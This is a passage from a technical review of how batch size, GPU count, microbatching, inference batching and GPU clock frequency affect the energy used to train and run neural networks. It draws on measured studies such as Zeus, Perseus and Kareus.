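In *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025), Huber, Kieckhefen and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs on up to 256 A100 GPUs, with 256 images per GPU, so the batch grew with the number of GPUs. GPU energy rose from 17.6 kWh on one GPU to 20.3 kWh on 256. The classification error stayed at about 28% for batches of up to 8,192 images, then rose to 42% at 65,536, the batch size on 256 GPUs.

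Runs on fewer GPUs used less energy, except within a single server. Each server had four GPUs, and its processors stayed fully switched on even when the run used only one GPU. Going from one GPU to four cut processor energy from 18.9 to 6.7 kWh and total energy from about 39 to 25 kWh. The saving came from sharing the server's fixed power among more GPUs, so it stops growing once all four are in use.

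These runs also show how inefficient the baseline in the CIFAR-10 experiment was. On four A100s, ResNet-50 needed about 0.2 watt-hours per thousand images. Latif and colleagues, who trained ResNet-152 on much smaller images, used 3 watt-hours per thousand even with 4,096 images per batch. ResNet-152 does about three times as much arithmetic as ResNet-50 on an image of the same size, and their measurement covered the whole server, but these differences are too small to explain a 15-fold gap.

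The second model Huber and colleagues studied was FourCastNet, which forecasts the weather. The table covers its main training phase of 80 epochs on A100s. Each batch is a set of global weather snapshots.

| GPUs | Batch size | Training time | GPU-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 140 hours | 560 | 121 kWh |
| 16 | 16 | 43 hours | 693 | 145 kWh |
| 16 | 64 | 41 hours | 651 | 136 kWh |
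| 32 | 32 | 28 hours | 909 | 176 kWh |
| 64 | 64 | 16 hours | 1,034 | 195 kWh |

The two runs on 16 GPUs isolate the effect of batch size. Quadrupling the batch saved 6% of the energy, not much more than the roughly 4% variation between repeated runs, and forecast errors increased slightly with the larger batch. The number of GPUs mattered far more. At a batch size of 64, going from 16 to 64 GPUs raised the energy by 43%, because each GPU then processed one snapshot at a time and the run took 59% more GPU-hours.

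Energy was roughly proportional to GPU-hours in all these runs, but the energy used per GPU-hour differed between models and chips. H100s trained FourCastNet in about a quarter less time than the same number of A100s, yet the total energy differed by less than 5%. GPU-hours are therefore a reasonable guide to energy only when the model and hardware stay the same.

### Measurements at equal quality

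The study closest to this question is *Zeus*, in which You, Chung and Chowdhury (2022) measured the energy needed to reach a fixed accuracy on six tasks, including speech recognition, image classification and fine-tuning the language model BERT. (The first author is Jie You, not the Yang You who developed LARS.) Each run used one V100 GPU, and batch sizes ranged from 8 examples to the largest that fitted in memory. They trained each model with four random seeds at every batch size, counted the epochs needed to reach the target, and multiplied by the measured energy per epoch. They also adjusted the learning rate to the batch size, using the square-root rule for optimisers such as Adam.

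The most energy-efficient batch size for each task used between 3.4% and 65.0% less energy than the usual one. For every task, energy use fell and then rose as batch size increased, as the simple model predicts. The best batch size was sometimes smaller than the usual one. For the speech model, whose usual batch was 192 recordings, a batch of 32 used the least energy and a batch of 48 took the least time.

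These results are the best evidence that an energy minimum exists, but they are little help in locating it for a large language model. The models were small, and no data had to move between GPUs. The targets were also modest, such as 65% accuracy on ImageNet. A stricter target means longer training and a higher critical batch size, which would probably move the minimum towards larger batches. Counting the whole computer's energy would probably do the same, since You and colleagues measured only the GPU's.

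The Zeus paper also compares Zeus with Pollux, which uses the gradient noise scale to adjust the batch size during training and aims to finish as quickly as possible. On four A40 GPUs, Zeus took 12% longer than Pollux to train the speech model and used 21% less energy. Zeus also controls the GPU's power limit, so the batch size accounts for only part of the difference.

A limited literature search found no study that measures the energy to reach a fixed loss in language-model pretraining across several batch sizes and model sizes. Two studies of language models instead keep the total batch size fixed and change how the batch is split across GPUs. The updates are then the same apart from rounding, so a split that uses less energy per token also uses less energy to reach any target loss.

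Zhang, Strati and Klimovic (2026), in *Characterizing Energy and Performance for Distributed Training of Large Language Models*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on 32 GH200s with 2.1 million tokens per batch. They varied the microbatch from one to four sequences and tried several ways of splitting the model. The fastest arrangements, typically those with larger microbatches and more data parallelism, drew the most power but used the least energy, because the shorter steps more than offset the higher power. The same held for a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. A developer can thus save energy by using each chip more fully, without enlarging the batch or training on more tokens.

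Go and colleagues found limits to this in models of 30 to 175 billion parameters, with 128 sequences per batch. On NVIDIA clusters, larger microbatches raised peak power and temperature whether or not they improved throughput. GPUs at the back of a server, where the air is already warm, ran up to 27% hotter than those at the front and slowed down to avoid overheating, so the other GPUs had to wait for them.

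The same experiments partly support using fewer GPUs. For GPT-3 175B with 16 pipeline stages, 32 H200s processed more tokens per second than 64 H100s and used less energy per token. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 76% more memory, so the model fitted on fewer servers and less data moved between them. For smaller models that needed little communication, the 64 H100s were faster and generally used less energy.

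### Why results from inference do not carry over

Much larger energy savings from batching are well established for inference, where a trained model answers requests. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 models on H100 and B200 GPUs and found that a larger batch could cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. For Qwen 3 32B on one B200, going from 128 to 512 simultaneous conversations lowered the energy per token from 0.209 to 0.151 joules.

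In inference, the batch size is the number of requests the GPU handles at once, and it has no effect on what the model has learned. A larger inference batch does not require extra tokens, as a training batch above the optimal size does, so energy per token can keep falling until the GPU is saturated or runs out of memory. The drawback is that each user waits longer for every token.

Inference also starts from much lower efficiency than training. Even with 512 requests, the GPU processes only 512 tokens each time it reads the weights, an eighth as many as in a single training sequence of 4,096 tokens.

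Extra GPUs can save energy in inference by providing memory for larger batches. After loading the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS, one H100 had only enough memory left to handle 64 requests at once. Two H100s could handle 2,048, and the lowest energy per token fell by 68%. In training, gradient accumulation removes this memory limit on batch size.

Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because larger batches should save energy while the model generates answers. Li and colleagues at Tencent measured the throughput of generation but not its energy use.

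### Savings from a lower clock frequency

Engineers can also save energy by running GPUs at a lower clock frequency, which doesn't change the updates and so needs no extra tokens. Dynamic power grows roughly with the cube of the frequency, while the time for a fixed amount of arithmetic is inversely proportional to it. For frequency f, relative to the normal one, and a static share of 20%, this gives

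relative energy = 0.2/f + 0.8 × f²

Lowering the frequency by 10% would save 13% of the energy and lengthen the computation by 11%. Real chips don't follow the formula exactly, but they do have a frequency at which energy use is lowest. When Zhang, Strati and Klimovic lowered the frequency of an A100 in stages from 1,410 to 240 megahertz, the energy per step first fell and then rose, as the longer running time began to outweigh the lower power.

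In a pipeline, some GPUs can slow down without delaying the run, because they would otherwise finish early and wait. Perseus finds these GPUs and lowers their frequency. Kareus, a later system by some of the same researchers, also reschedules communication. Wu and colleagues tested both on 16 A100s, with models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. Perseus saved 6.9–11.5% of the energy and lengthened steps by at most 1.4%, while Kareus saved 7.1–22.1% and made most runs faster. The group's headline figure of 28.3% is Kareus's largest energy saving over Perseus at equal speed.

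Results for larger systems are only emulated. Wu and colleagues used measurements from their small cluster to predict the effect of Perseus on Llama 3.3 70B with 1,280 to 10,240 GPUs. The predicted energy saving was 15.0% with 16 microbatches per pipeline and 13.5% with 128. Over that range, the pipeline bubble shrinks from 36% to 7%, according to the formula for a simple schedule with ten stages. Because the saving fell only slightly, developers who already use many microbatches could still benefit from lower frequencies.

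A power limit is a cruder way to achieve the same thing, since the GPU lowers its frequency to stay below the limit. In the experiments by You and colleagues, the best power limit saved 3.0–31.5% of the energy, compared with 3.4–65.0% for the best batch size. Choosing both together saved 23.8–74.7%, though training sometimes took longer. Batch size had the larger potential effect, but some of the usual batch sizes were far from the best.

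Enlarging a language model's batch can increase training energy if the batch size is already reasonable. In the Qwen run described earlier, each batch had 0.5 million tokens, split into eight microbatches that passed through two pipeline stages. Perseus cut the run's energy by 6.9% without lengthening the step. Quadrupling the batch would shrink the pipeline bubble and reduce the time per token by 8.3%. Energy per token would fall by 1.7% if waiting GPUs draw only static power, and by 8.3% if they draw full power. But with the critical batch size of 16 million tokens assumed in the simple model, the larger batch would need 9.5% more tokens, so the run would use more energy in either case.
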